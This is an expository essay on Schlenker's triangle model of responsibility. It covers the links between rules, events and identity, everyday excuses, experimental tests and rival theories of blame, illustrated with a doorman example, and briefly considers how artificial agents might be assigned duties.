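# Schlenker's triangle model of responsibility and the duties of artificial agents

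## What the triangle model says

The triangle model of responsibility is a social psychology theory of when people hold someone responsible for an event. Barry Schlenker, a psychologist at the University of Florida, published it in *Psychological Review* in 1994 with Britt, Pennington, Murphy and Doherty. They proposed that the judgement depends on how strongly three things are linked: a rule, the event, and the identity of the person being judged. Other researchers have since applied the model to workplaces, and computer scientists in Turin drew on it to design artificial agents. An artificial agent is software that pursues goals by choosing its own actions; the term does not imply consciousness or moral standing.

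Cristina Baroglio, a member of the Turin group, gave the shortest illustration in *Accountability* (2019), a lecture on carrying ideas from the social sciences into software engineering. Her example is a doorman named Luca. A doorman should open the door when the bell rings, and that is enough to make Luca responsible for opening it. If the visitor is still waiting ten minutes later, people will ask where Luca was, rather than question a guest who was standing nearer to the door.

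### Three elements and three links

Each corner of the triangle covers more than the doorman example suggests. A prescription is a rule, standard, instruction or goal for what someone should do in a situation. An event is the action or situation being judged, together with its consequences. Identity covers the actor's roles, commitments, qualities and aims that are relevant to the event. Li, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *The Neural Basis of Responsibility Attribution in Decision-Making*, illustrated the terms with noise in a classroom. Students should not make noise during a lecture, but construction workers may make noise at work. If noise disrupts the professor, it matters whether a student in the class or a builder outside is making it. The noise may be equally disruptive in both cases, but the rule about quiet in class applies only to the student.

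Baroglio's example uses the word "event" a little loosely. Her event is the bell, which calls for an action that nobody has yet taken. For someone judging Luca afterwards, the event also includes what he did and what resulted. The definition covers both the event that someone considers when deciding what to do and the fuller event that someone considers when assigning blame after the action.

Schlenker and his co-authors focused the theory on the sides of the triangle. The event-prescription link is how clearly a set of prescriptions applies to the event, such as whether the house rules cover this bell at this hour. The prescription-identity link is how far those prescriptions bind the actor because of who they are or what role they hold. Luca took the job of doorman, and the guest did not. The identity-event link is how strongly the actor is connected to the event, especially through control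 over it. For Luca, this depends on whether he was at his post and able to work the lock.

The 1994 paper combines the links in a one-sentence central claim, which Guglielmo (2015) quotes in full in *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of psychological theories of moral judgement. People hold an actor responsible to the extent that a clear set of prescriptions applies to the event, the actor's identity appears to bind them to those prescriptions, and the actor appears to have, or to have had, personal control over the event. The paper's example of such control is producing the consequences on purpose. Li and colleagues report that the same paper describes responsibility as a "psychological adhesive" between an actor and an event.

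The phrase "to the extent that" makes responsibility a matter of degree, so Luca can be more or less responsible for the visitor on the step. As stated, the claim doesn't specify how much weight each link has or how far a strong link can make up for a weak one. Because of the word "appears", the model also covers mistaken judgements. If the visitor wrongly believes that Luca was at his desk, the visitor will hold him responsible, and the model predicts that judgement without implying that it is fair.

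Older theories contained parts of this model. Guglielmo compares the event-prescription link to an element of Kelly Shaver's theory, the actor's appreciation that the action was wrong, and the identity-event link to controllability, the basis of Bernard Weiner's theory. The prescription-identity link adds the actor's obligations in the situation, which makes it the most interesting side of the triangle for anyone assigning roles to doormen or software.

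### Where the model came from

Schlenker came to responsibility by way of embarrassment and excuses. The University of Florida's *Publications* (2012), a list of his writings, includes a book called *Impression Management* in 1980, chapters on accountability in 1989 and 1991, and then the triangle model. He applied the model to organisations in 1997 and published a paper on excuses and character in 2001. (A paper of 1978 also has "triangle model" in its title. It concerns cooperators and competitors in conflict, and the model in it is a different one.)

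*Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change Following Counterattitudinal Behavior* (Schlenker, Leary and colleagues, 1980), an article from the same year as the book, illustrates the early approach. It defined self-presentation as the attempt, conscious or not, to control the images of oneself that one projects to real or imagined others. A predicament is an event that threatens those images. People respond to predicaments with accounts, of which the two main kinds are excuses and justifications. An excuse plays down one's responsibility, as when Luca says that someone had locked him in the cellar. A justification admits responsibility and plays down the harm, as when Luca says that he saw the visitor through the glass and recognized him as a thief.

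The article applied these ideas to an old laboratory puzzle. When experimenters induce people to argue against their own opinions, the speakers often shift their opinions towards what they have just said. In some studies a small payment produced the larger shift, and in others a large payment did. Schlenker and his co-authors reasoned that the shift is itself a justification, since nobody can fault speakers for a view they do not find objectionable. A large payment normally supplies an excuse ("I did it for the money"), so poorly paid speakers have the greater need to justify themselves. If the payment looks like a bribe, well-paid speakers have more to justify, and their opinions should shift more. Three experiments supported both predictions. Opinions also shifted further when speakers thought they were addressing an audience that had watched them act.

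The experiments came fourteen years before the triangle model and do not test its three links. But the model clearly builds on ideas in the article, because the article already treats responsibility as something an actor can dispute before an audience. The model added an account of where such a dispute can start, since an excuse has to weaken at least one link.

### Six ways to be responsible

The word "responsible" is ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a short story about a ship's captain named Smith, in which the word keeps changing its meaning. Nicole Vincent, a philosopher who built a taxonomy of responsibility concepts, distinguished six senses of the word in the story. Baroglio retold the story in her lecture, but put the captain and the triangle on separate slides. The right-hand column below compares the two, and the comparison is neither Vincent's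 nor Schlenker's.

| Sense | In the captain's story | Place in the triangle model |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Smith had always been a highly responsible person | A quality that may form part of his identity |
| Role | As captain he was responsible for the safety of passengers and crew | The prescription-identity link |
| Outcome | He got drunk on his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship and many lives | The judgement that the model explains |
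| Causal | His lawyer argued that alcohol and a passing depression were responsible for his misconduct | Bears on the identity-event link |
| Capacity | Medical experts replied that he was fully responsible when he began to drink, since he was not depressed then | Bears on the identity-event link |
| Liability | He should take responsibility for the families' losses, but his employer will probably have to, since he is insolvent and uninsured | Outside the model |

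The model is meant to explain outcome responsibility. Role responsibility is one part of it, since Smith would be a drunk passenger if he were not the captain. The courtroom dispute is about the identity-event link. The defence argues that Smith did not control the event, and the prosecution's experts argue that he did. Alcohol may have caused the misconduct, but it has no role and no rule binds it, so it cannot be responsible in Schlenker's sense. Liability is the clearest example of what the model leaves out. The employer pays because Smith cannot, and Smith's ability to pay does not affect any of the three links.

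Guglielmo found the same ambiguity in the research literature, where "responsibility" sometimes means causation alone, sometimes a general obligation (who is responsible for cleaning up?) and sometimes simply blame. He concluded that it is a poor basis for a theory of moral judgement. That may be too harsh on the triangle model, which names its components separately, but it is a fair warning about the data, since two people who rate "how responsible" the captain was may be answering different questions.

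### Felt responsibility and the judgement of others

It is also unclear who judges the actor to be responsible. In the sentence that Guglielmo quotes, other people do. But according to Li and colleagues, Schlenker and his co-authors also proposed that the strength of the links determines the actor's own sense of responsibility and, before the action, affects the actor's determination to achieve the goal. Baroglio took up only the actor's own view. On her slide, an individual perceives a responsibility when the links are strong, and she marked the whole triangle "inside the agent".

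Felt responsibility and attributed responsibility can easily differ. Suppose Luca has swapped shifts with a colleague by word of mouth and the roster still carries his name. He hears the bell from the kitchen and feels no responsibility for it, but a manager who has seen only the roster will hold him responsible. The roster records a third kind, which Jønsson and Fasano (2025), in *Theorizing subjective responsibility at work*, call objective responsibility, meaning the duties that an organisation lays down in job descriptions, goals and hierarchies. They contrast it with subjective responsibility, a changing state of mind that individuals regulate in response to outside demands and their own values. They searched the organisational psychology literature and found only rudimentary theory on subjective responsibility, and they repeat a complaint from almost 25 years earlier that the field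 has no overarching definition of responsibility.

Actors also have a motive to see things differently from their judges. People tend to credit themselves with good outcomes and to put bad ones down to circumstances or to others. In the 1980 experiments, subjects who had taken large payments tried to make those payments look more legitimate than observers thought they were. So an actor's report of feeling responsible is weak evidence of what others will conclude. It can still be good evidence about the actor. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of their own in which volunteers reported a stronger sense of responsibility when they worked individually than when they worked with teammates. A brain response to the outcomes tracked those ratings and did not track ratings of happiness. (The same authors use "responsibility attribution" for the guilt or pride that actors feel afterwards,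 which is close to the reverse of what the phrase usually means.)

### What accountability adds

Accountability is a relation between two parties: one may demand an account, and the other must give it. For Schlenker, accountability differs from responsibility because it also requires an external audience. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on accountability at work, lists the 1994 paper among those that make this distinction. The review also describes a "pyramid model of accountability" in Schlenker's papers of 1991 and 1994, a name that fits a triangle with an observer above it. In this model, audiences develop standards of conduct, measure people against them, and reward or punish them accordingly.

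The distinction between responsibility and accountability was less firm in practice. Hall and colleagues cite Schlenker's 1991 chapter for the view that responsibility is a component of accountability, and on that view the evaluating audience may include the actor. Sheer and Weigold, in *Managing Threats to Identity*, presented the same three links as a "triangle model of accountability", and Weigold had written both of the earlier accountability chapters with Schlenker. The best reading is that the three links determine how responsible the actor is for an event, and the actor becomes accountable when there is somebody to answer to.

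An audience also changes behaviour. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked people to grade their own essays and told some of them to expect to explain and defend the grades to another person. This expectation reduced self-flattery without any change to the essay or to who had written it.

Baroglio argued that the audience must also have a right to ask, and used her own university as an example. The University of Turin has 26 departments. A breach of European data protection law could bring a fine, which Baroglio put at 20 million euros, and the Dean is liable for it whatever the circumstances. Suppose every department feels responsible and checks its own compliance, but a student complains that one of them has exposed private data. The Dean then has to find out what the department checked and how, whom to ask there, and on what authority. The department's feeling of responsibility doesn't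 settle any of these questions. Baroglio proposed fixing in advance who owes an account to whom and under what conditions, and having the people concerned accept this.

### From judging actors to assigning duties

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), a paper on algorithms for reasoning about responsibility, argues that any ethical artificial agent needs to judge responsibility both before and after an action. Beforehand, the agent should anticipate responsibility so that it can avoid exposing itself or others to blame and sanctions. Afterwards, it should be able to attribute responsibility to itself and others so that it can begin repairs. The triangle model can help with either task when the judges are human, because it is a theory of how people judge responsibility.

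The triangle model assumes that Luca is already the doorman. Given the bell, the house rules and his role, it predicts how strongly people will hold him responsible, but it gives no guidance on whether he was the right choice for the job. Before the bell rings, a designer has to decide which duties the agent should take on. Baroglio pointed out what goes wrong when the designer simply imposes a duty and attaches a penalty. An agent that lacks the capability will fail however heavy the penalty is, and a rational agent that prefers the penalty to the task will skip the task and explain nothing.

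## The three links and the excuses that break them

The building's manager finds the visitor still on the step and asks Luca why the door is shut. Luca could answer that nobody told him to open it after ten at night, that the night porter deals with the bell at that hour, or that the lock had jammed. Each answer disputes a different link, and the manager would need different evidence to refute each one.

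*Schlenker's Triangle*, a page on the website Changing Minds, sorts everyday excuses the same way, under the headings "unclear obligation", "no obligation" and "no control". By its account, people use excuses to play down their responsibility in their own eyes as well as in other people's. An excuse can still be true. Luca's lock, for example, may really have jammed.

### "Nobody told me to"

The event-prescription link connects the rules to the situation, regardless of who is on duty. A house rule to answer the bell within a minute, day or night, applies to this bell whether the doorman is Luca or someone else.

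A rule can be ambiguous, as when it tells staff to admit callers "at reasonable hours". It can be missing, as when the rules cover only the front door and a visitor comes to the garden gate. Two rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires Luca to open promptly and another forbids him to admit anyone who can't prove their identity. Both are clear, but he can't follow both when a stranger without papers rings the bell. The central claim of the 1994 paper, as Guglielmo quotes it, requires a clear and well-defined *set* of prescriptions, so a conflict between two clear rules can still weaken the link.

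*Schlenker's Triangle* gives "You didn't tell me I should do that as well" as a sample excuse and notes that vagueness helps the person making an excuse. There are many uncertain cases between knowing and not knowing, and any of them might be an honest misunderstanding, so the excuse is hard to refute. The manager can show Luca the house rules, but they prove only that a rule existed. To show that he knew about it, she needs something like a briefing sheet with his signature, or a logbook in which he recorded letting people in at eleven the week before. The logbook is better evidence, since people sign briefing sheets without reading them.

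Real excuses don't always fit under one heading. The same page lists "I don't normally have responsibility for that" under unclear obligation, although anyone who says it is talking about their own role. The manager can tell which problem she has by asking whether any doorman in Luca's place would have been unsure about the bell. If so, the rule needs rewriting, but if only Luca was unsure, the problem is how the rule applies to him.

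### "It's not my job"

The prescription-identity link connects the rules with the actor. A role is the most obvious source of this link, but a promise can also create it. If the doorman's brother has agreed to watch the door for an hour, people will expect him to answer the bell even though nobody employs him. Membership can create the link too. Residents may have a rule against letting strangers in, which applies to them because they live there. A resident who prides herself on being a good neighbour may feel bound to open the door even when nobody else would expect it of her.

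The link is weak when the role belongs to someone else or has vague limits, and it can also weaken when one person has competing roles. Suppose Luca is the building's first-aider as well as its doorman, and the bell rings while he is treating a resident who has collapsed. Each role's rules are clear. They clash only because Luca holds both roles, so hiring a second person would end the clash. A second doorman would not help with the stranger who has no papers, because the two door rules would conflict for that doorman too.

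"It's not in my job description" is the classic excuse here, and "I did not agree to do that" is another. *Schlenker's Triangle* contrasts these flat denials with excuses that rely on vagueness, because a flat denial removes the speaker from the matter entirely. It is also easier to check. If Luca says the porter covers the bell after ten, the manager can look at the roster and his contract and ask the porter. A message in which Luca accepted the late shift would defeat the excuse even if the roster had the porter's name on it.

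The wording of a duty can create an excuse. In one of the page's examples, the speaker says that the instructions asked for something "where possible" and that it was not possible in this case. Ordinarily, a jammed lock excuses Luca for not opening the door, but he still has a duty to open it. If his contract tells him to open the door promptly "where possible", he can argue that he had no duty at all while the lock was jammed. The drafter probably meant to be reasonable, but those two words can turn a problem with control into a dispute about obligation.

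### "I couldn't help it"

The identity-event link connects the actor with what happened, and control is the main part of it. Luca has control only if he has a working lock, the skill to operate it, and some way of knowing that a visitor is outside, and if nobody is forcing him to keep the door shut. Guglielmo notes that Shaver's older theory lists several such conditions separately, including causal contribution, awareness of the consequences, intent, and freedom from coercion. In Weiner's theory, people do not hold someone responsible when the cause was uncontrollable, as with a heart attack.

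*Schlenker's Triangle* divides excuses about control into four kinds, according to whether the speaker could not control nature, an object, another person or himself. A storm may have cut the power to Luca's door, the key may have snapped, a security guard may have refused to hand over the key, or Luca may have fainted. Someone who loses control of himself may also say "I just don't know what got into me", an example from *Motivated explanation*, an article on how people avoid responsibility and shift blame. This suggests that the "real me" did not give offence. In the triangle's terms, the speaker admits that his body did it but denies that his identity had much to do with it. The article observes that such excuses can be disingenuous but that people sometimes offer them sincerely, even to themselves.

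Lack of foresight is another common excuse, and having to answer to someone seems to encourage it. Tetlock, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and a colleague studied what they called counterfactual excuse-making, or denying responsibility by saying "I couldn't have known". Their participants made a stock investment decision whose outcome depended on unforeseeable circumstances. Those who had to account for the decision were particularly likely to make this excuse. They then denied responsibility for the outcome and played down how much control they had had over the decision process. Denying responsibility for the outcome is reasonable, since nobody could have foreseen it, but playing down their control is harder to defend because they still chose the stock.

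People can also feel responsible for results they only appear to control. Li and colleagues put volunteers in a brain scanner and asked them to press a button when they thought one second had passed. The volunteers believed that their accuracy and a partner's together decided whether the team won, but the experimenters had fixed nearly all the results in advance. Fifteen volunteers then rated their pride on a nine-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.7 when the partner seemed to have won the round for the team and 6.9 when the volunteer seemed to have won it. That fits the identity-event link, since the team won in both cases and the difference was which player seemed to have earned the win. But pride was highest, at 7.7, when both players had apparently done well. If pride depended only on how far the result was one's own doing, sole credit should have scored highest. Pride is an imperfect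 measure of responsibility, and people may enjoy sharing a success.

Researchers disagree about where intention fits in the triangle model. Suppose one doorman dozes off and another sees the visitor, dislikes him and leaves him in the rain. Both could have opened the door, but most people would judge the second more harshly. Guglielmo objects that the model leaves intention out, and that control is too coarse a concept to separate murder from manslaughter. Woolfolk and colleagues, in *Cognition*, instead group the model with theories that emphasize both control and intention. The sentence from 1994 mentions intention, but only as an example of control, so it gives some support to each side. Under the model, the spiteful doorman can therefore count as more strongly linked to the event, although his spite is not a separate factor.

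Luca's excuse was that the lock had jammed. An electronic record showing that two residents came in during those ten minutes would defeat it. So would evidence that he had caused the lock to fail, for example by wedging the door open all afternoon and bending the bolt. In that case the excuse is true but doesn't help him much, because he had control earlier. The experts who testified about Captain Smith reasoned the same way about the moment he began to drink. The triangle model allows for this because its central claim covers control that an actor used to have.

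The philosophical article *The Power of Excuses* asks what unites the varied considerations that people offer as excuses, including tiredness, stress, deadlines, a crying baby, poverty, duress and ignorance. In psychological terms, the triangle model suggests that each excuse can make at least one link seem weaker to a judge. Most of these excuses concern control. Ignorance is the exception, since Luca might not know the rule, or might not know that someone was at the door. This leaves open the article's philosophical question of why such considerations *ought* to change our response.

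### Which excuse people choose

If the model is right, people who need an excuse should look for the weakest link. Sheer and Weigold tested this in 1995 by asking subjects to choose among accounts that related to each of the three links. As they predicted, when only one link was weak or ambiguous, subjects preferred accounts that focused on that link. So if the house rules are vague but Luca is on the roster and the lock works, we would expect him to say that nobody told him to open the door, rather than that the lock had jammed.

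The finding suggests that excuses reflect a fairly skilled reading of the situation rather than random self-defence. It is also useful to managers. If one doorman says the rule was unclear, he may be covering for himself, but if five in a row say so, the manager should probably reread the rule.

But the subjects chose from accounts that the experimenters had already written, which is easier than inventing an excuse in front of an angry manager. The prediction also concerned cases with a single weak link, so we can't infer from it what Luca would say if the rules were vague and the lock was also faulty. If all three links are strong, he has little basis for an excuse and might do better to apologize or justify what he did. A preference for one excuse also doesn't show that an audience would believe it.

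### When an excuse protects and when it backfires

*Excuses and Character*, which Schlenker wrote with Pontari and Christopher in 2001, examines how audiences judge excuses. The University of Florida's list of his work gives its subtitle as "Personal and social implications of excuses". The three psychologists published a follow-up on the problems with excuses in 2002. Schlenker explained their thinking in a radio interview with Arditti and Skirble for *Wordmaster*, a Voice of America programme about language.

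He began with the benefits of excuses. Much of the research from the 1980s onwards had found that they protect self-esteem, make people feel better and may help them keep relationships. Someone who misses a lunch date does less damage by inventing an obstacle than by admitting they had better things to do. The triangle model explains why excuses work. If the links between Luca and the shut door are weak, it is weak evidence of what sort of person or doorman he is. Luca can regret the incident without thinking less of himself, and the visitor can be annoyed without concluding that Luca is rude.

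Other psychologists had gone further and recommended that therapists help their clients make excuses. Schlenker and his colleagues thought psychologists had become too favorable toward excuses, and they set out to document when people react badly to them.

In the study he described, students read about hypothetical people who had let others down. In one case, a businessperson misses an important meeting, loses a deal for the company and blames the traffic. Some students learned that a news report had confirmed the traffic jam. Others learned that there had been an accident, but that employees in the same building had arrived more or less on time. In another case, someone blames the flu for unfinished work. Flu is going around in both versions, but in one, almost nobody else is having trouble getting work done.

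When the corroboration was poor or missing, the students blamed the person much more and thought the explanation less legitimate. They also rated the person's character as worse, seeing them as deceitful, ineffective and self-absorbed. They liked and respected the person less and would not want to trust them with an important job.

The poorly corroborated excuses could still have been true, since there had been an accident and the flu was going around. But other people in similar circumstances had managed, which counted against the excuse-makers because it suggests that they had more control than they claimed. Luca has the same problem if he says the door was jammed but three residents used it, even if the lock sometimes sticks.

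A failed excuse can therefore leave the actor worse off than silence. If the manager disbelieves Luca, he still has to account for the shut door, and she now has a reason to think that he lies. The damage then extends from the one event to his identity, and it will affect how she judges the next event.

Schlenker said an excuse works best when it appears sincere, seems to have corroboration, and doesn't try to drag somebody else down. Under those conditions, he said, the excuse "becomes transformed into the reason". The last condition is especially awkward for anyone who says "it's not my job", since the obvious next question is whose job it was. Schlenker also pointed out that overuse can ruin an excuse. He thought a child whose dog really has eaten the homework should say so, but should not be surprised if the teacher finds it self-serving.

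The students were judging strangers from written descriptions. A manager who has worked with Luca for ten years might forgive a weak excuse, or might notice that he has blamed a jammed lock four times this month. The model also suggests that an excuse can hurt Luca even when she believes him. "I don't know how to work the new panel" is a good excuse for tonight, but it also gives her a reason to assign the door to someone else.

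Researchers disagree about whether excuses reduce responsibility or only blame. According to Guglielmo, Shaver held that a person with an acceptable excuse can be fully responsible and still escape blame. Guglielmo finds this puzzling because Shaver defines an excuse as a claim that the actor did not intend the consequences, and intent is one of Shaver's conditions for responsibility. An accepted excuse should therefore reduce responsibility too. Schlenker's definition avoids this problem because it makes reducing responsibility the purpose of an excuse. Guglielmo also found no evidence that people always consider excuses before they assign blame, so the manager Luca is talking to may have already made up her mind.

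### Strengthening the links in advance

The judgments described so far come after something has gone wrong, but Captain Smith was responsible for his passengers before he had done anything wrong. The paper *Healthcare, Responsibility and Golden Opportunities* calls this the "obligation-sense" of "responsibility". The same three links matter for this kind of responsibility, and someone who assigns a duty can strengthen them before anything happens.

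The manager can strengthen the event-prescription link by writing a rule that covers the bell, the hours and the time allowed, and by deciding now which rule takes priority when a caller has no papers. She can strengthen the prescription-identity link by asking Luca to accept the late shift by name and settling who answers the bell when he is giving first aid. She can strengthen the identity-event link by testing the lock, training him on the panel and giving him the authority to call a locksmith at night. He should also be able to hear the bell from the kitchen.

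It would be a mistake to strengthen only the first two links, with clear rules and a signed roster, and leave the third alone because a new lock costs more. That would give the doorman a clear duty that he can't carry out. In Jønsson and Fasano's theory, how responsible people feel depends partly on their own power and competence, so Luca may stop feeling responsible for a door he can't open, even if his contract makes it his duty.

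There is less direct evidence than one might expect on how far a manager can raise felt responsibility by redesigning a job. In job characteristics theory, an influential account of how the design of work affects employees, a job's features have their effects through psychological states, including felt responsibility for outcomes. But Jønsson and Fasano report that a meta-analysis 25 years later found that researchers still generally left those states out of their studies.

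Most of the manager's precautions also produce records. The signed rules make it hard for Luca to say that nobody told him, the roster makes it hard to say that it was someone else's shift, and the lock's log makes it hard to invent a fault. The same log will also support his account when the lock really does jam. In Schlenker's study, poor corroboration hurt excuse-makers, so good records are as useful to an honest doorman as they are to his manager.

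## Tests of the model and what rival theories add

If excuses work by weakening the links, people should judge responsibility by those links. Schlenker and his co-authors tested this in two studies published with the model in 1994.

In Study 1, people attributed more responsibility to an actor as the combined strength of the three links increased. According to Guglielmo, people judged how responsible a worker was for his or her job performance, and each link contributed independently to that judgement. This result counts against simpler theories. If people cared only about control, it would make no difference whether the task was part of the worker's job once they knew how much control the worker had.

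In Study 2, people sought out information relevant to the links before they judged. This is useful additional evidence, because people who rate a case written by someone else can use only the facts they are given, and might pay attention to a job description simply because it is there. Asking for the job description is better evidence that they think it matters. It doesn't show how much weight they will give it, since a manager can ask to see the roster and then ignore it.

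### How the links combine

"Combined strength" could mean several things, and they give very different answers when one link is weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the house rules clearly cover the bell (0.9) and Luca is clearly on duty (0.9), but the lock is almost unusable (0.1). Luca's responsibility is fairly high (0.63) if people average the links, but close to zero (0.08) if they multiply them.

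Whether people average or multiply the links also affects what a manager should do. Repairing the lock raises the third link from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 0.27 to the average whatever the state of the other links. Under multiplication, the same repair adds 0.65 if the rules and the roster are clear, but less than 0.01 if both of those links are at 0.1. A manager who wants Luca to be responsible for the door should therefore look for the weakest link if people multiply, but can improve whichever link is easiest to improve if they average.

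The finding that each link contributes independently fits both averaging and multiplication. Across the four combinations of strong and weak rules and rosters, repairing the lock adds a mean of 0.27 under averaging and 0.20 under multiplication, so an experimenter would see an effect of the lock in either case. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to check whether the lock matters more when the other two links are strong. Even then, the answer would depend on how people use the rating scale. If their ratings follow the logarithm of the responsibility they perceive, links that they multiply will look like links that they add.

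So the 1994 results do not decide between the two rules. Weiner's work gives some reason to doubt simple averaging, at least in extreme cases. In his theory, people do not assign any responsibility when the cause was uncontrollable, and Guglielmo says Weiner reviewed a wealth of evidence that perceived control influences these judgements. If Luca has a heart attack on his way to the door, he should not be two-thirds responsible just because the rules were clear and he had signed the roster. But this shows only that a missing link can cancel the others, and people might still average links that are weak but not missing.

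### Later studies that used the model

Judges may also differ in how strong they think the links are. Christopher and Schlenker applied the model to one such difference in *The Protestant Work Ethic and Attributions of Responsibility* (2005). The Protestant work ethic is the belief that hard work is a moral duty and that it leads to success. The two parts of this belief concern different links. A manager who thinks hard work is a duty may hold Luca to a stricter rule than the one in his contract, and if she also thinks effort brings success, she may overestimate his control over the result. We could not tell just from her holding him more responsible which of the two beliefs led her to do so.

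The introduction to the brain-imaging study by Li and colleagues describes the triangle, but the experiment follows Weiner's theory of how people come to feel pride and guilt. The experiment varied which player had apparently done well. All the volunteers had the same instructions and the same place in a two-person team, so the prescriptions and the volunteers' obligations did not change. The study can therefore provide some evidence about the identity-event link, but not about the other two links.

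The design did separate credit from reward. Volunteers first learned whether the team had won, and a few seconds later learned how each player had performed. After a loss, guilt averaged 6.6 on the nine-point scale when only the volunteer had done badly, 5.2 when both had, and 4.9 when only the partner had. The last two figures did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The model would predict the high score for sole failure, but 4.9 is surprisingly high for somebody else's mistake. Perhaps the volunteers felt responsible as members of the team, or perhaps they were rating how bad they felt about losing. Their pride ratings were similarly hard to interpret, since they correlated at 0.72 with ratings of happiness.

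The main result concerned the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds. Li and colleagues compared wins that the volunteer had apparently earned alone with wins that both players had earned. Volunteers whose activity in this region was relatively higher for solo wins also reported relatively more pride in them, with a correlation of 0.52. However, the paper's discussion calls the relationship inverse, which is closer to the group averages, where shared wins had the lowest activity and the highest pride.

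The correlation also comes from only fifteen people, because the researchers excluded three of the eighteen they scanned. With a sample that small, the observed 0.52 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to about 0.8. The researchers found no region they could tie to guilt. They also wondered whether the volunteers had been honest about their pride, since some areas involved in learning from rewards responded most strongly to solo wins. These findings provide little evidence for or against the triangle model.

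### Does control cover intention?

Guglielmo's main objection to the model is that it leaves out intention. He has a stake in this criticism, since he, Bertram Malle and Andrew Monroe developed a competing theory of blame in which intention is central.

The 1994 claim does cover intended harm, as an example of control, but a narrower form of the objection remains. Imagine two doormen who both see a visitor in the rain and know that he will get soaked. One leaves the door shut because he wants the visitor to suffer, the other because he wants to finish his crossword. Most people would think worse of the spiteful one, but control can't explain why, since both men have the same control over the door.

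In an experiment that Guglielmo reviews, the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested separately how a person's desires and beliefs affect the way others judge their actions. In one story, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would burn him, and whether it did. Her desire and belief both affected how wrong people thought her action was, but the outcome made almost no difference. All three affected how much blame people thought she deserved.

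One possible reply on Schlenker's behalf is that identity includes a person's aims, so the spiteful doorman is more closely connected to the soaked visitor because he wanted the visitor to get soaked. This would work, but it would make the identity-event link depend on more than control, and the 1994 paper's central claim describes the link only in terms of control.

The better reply is that the two doormen are equally *responsible* for the soaked visitor, but one of them is more to blame. Guglielmo accepts this kind of distinction, noting that people who do harm for a good reason, such as self-defence, can be fully responsible but hardly blameworthy. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, a chapter on when a wrongdoer's state of mind matters, also distinguishes judgements of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character, because people rely on mental states to different degrees in each.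 On this view, the triangle model is incomplete as a theory of blame, but its account of responsibility can still be correct. But anyone who tests the model has to make sure that participants are rating responsibility and not blame, which is difficult when everyday speech uses one word for both.

### How other theories handle intention and duty

The competing theories differ over where intention comes in and whether a person's duties have a place of their own.

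| Theory | Intention | Duty or role |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle model | One way of having control | A separate link |
| Weiner | No separate place | No separate place |
| Shaver | One of five conditions for responsibility | No separate place, though the actor must appreciate that the action was wrong |
| Malle | Decides which questions people ask next | One of the questions about unintended harm |
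| Alicke | One of the judgements that dislike can distort | No separate place in Guglielmo's account |

Weiner's theory has the same difficulty with intention as the triangle model, but it explains more of what happens after the judgement. People who think a bad outcome was controllable tend to feel anger and retaliate, while those who think it was uncontrollable tend to feel sympathy and help. Schlenker's central claim covers only the judgement. Shaver's theory gives intention a clear role, but he meant it as an account of how people *should* assign responsibility. Evidence that people don't follow it would not refute it, whereas the triangle model can be tested against how people actually judge.

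The most serious competitor is the Path Model of Blame (Malle, Guglielmo, and Monroe, 2014). In this theory, people ask a series of questions, and each answer determines the next. When the manager finds the visitor soaked, she first asks whether a person caused it. If Luca did, she asks whether he meant to. If he meant to, she asks for his reasons, and "I recognized him as a thief" might clear him. If he didn't, she asks whether he should have prevented it and whether he could have.

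Those last two questions are close to the triangle's prescription-identity and identity-event links. The Path Model therefore contains much of the triangle, but uses it only for unintended harm. It also has some evidence about order that the 1994 studies don't provide. When people learned of a negative event and could ask for more information, Guglielmo and Malle found that they asked in the sequence that the model predicts, even under time pressure. (That work was still under review when Guglielmo cited it, and it came from two of the model's own developers.)

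The triangle model still has some advantages. It separates whether a rule is clear from whether it applies to this person, and those problems need different remedies. It also takes duty into account when the act is deliberate. Suppose Luca and a guest both see the visitor and decide to stay in their chairs. Both acted intentionally, and their reasons may be equally lazy, but only Luca has failed to do his job. The Path Model could handle this at the start, when people notice that someone has broken a norm, but it has no separate step for asking whom the norm applied to. Finally, people assign blame only when something bad has happened, while the triangle model also applies to a doorman who has just started his shift or has done his job well.

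### When the judgement comes before the evidence

All of these theories except Alicke's assume that people look at the facts and then reach a verdict. In the culpable control model of Alicke (2000), the verdict can come first. People react immediately to the actor or the outcome, then review the evidence in a way that favours blaming whoever provoked the worst reaction, a process Alicke calls blame validation. A manager who already dislikes Luca might decide that the lock couldn't have been very stiff. For the triangle model, this would mean that a strong identity-event link sometimes results from holding someone responsible.

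In one of Alicke's experiments, people read about a driver who had a car accident while hurrying home to hide something. They saw him as more of a cause of the accident if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding a gift. But Guglielmo points out that this might be a reasonable inference, because someone who keeps cocaine at home may also be a more reckless driver.

Four studies by Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis allow a more direct comparison. In them, a man shoots an intruder who turns out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. If people blame the man simply because the outcome is worse, the outcome should affect blame directly. If they first conclude that he was careless, it should affect blame through their ratings of negligence. Guglielmo reports that the path through negligence was significant in all four studies, with an average correlation of 0.42. The direct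 path averaged 0.17 and was significant in only one. So people mostly reached blame by judging the man's conduct, as we would expect from the triangle model. But the outcome also influenced that judgement, and we can't tell from these figures whether the influence was a bias or a sensible inference.

Rules can influence perceived intention in a similar way. In another experiment, people thought breaking a dress code was more intentional than following one. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who runs experiments on everyday concepts, found a version of this effect with a story about a chief executive whose decision had a side effect he did not care about. When the side effect was to violate a Nazi law, 81% of people said he had brought it about intentionally, compared with only 30% when it was to comply with the law. Violating the law was morally better, so people were evidently responding to the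 broken rule. Guglielmo explains this as ordinary reasoning, since people usually avoid breaking rules and someone who breaks one has therefore probably accepted doing so.

A clear rule strengthens the triangle model's event-prescription link, but it may also strengthen the identity-event link by making people think that whoever broke the rule meant to. The model's simple diagram doesn't show this complication. A researcher can describe the rule and the actor's control separately in a written story and measure the effect of each. But a manager has to infer how much control Luca had from the same facts that show he broke a rule, so in her judgement the two links may strengthen or weaken together.

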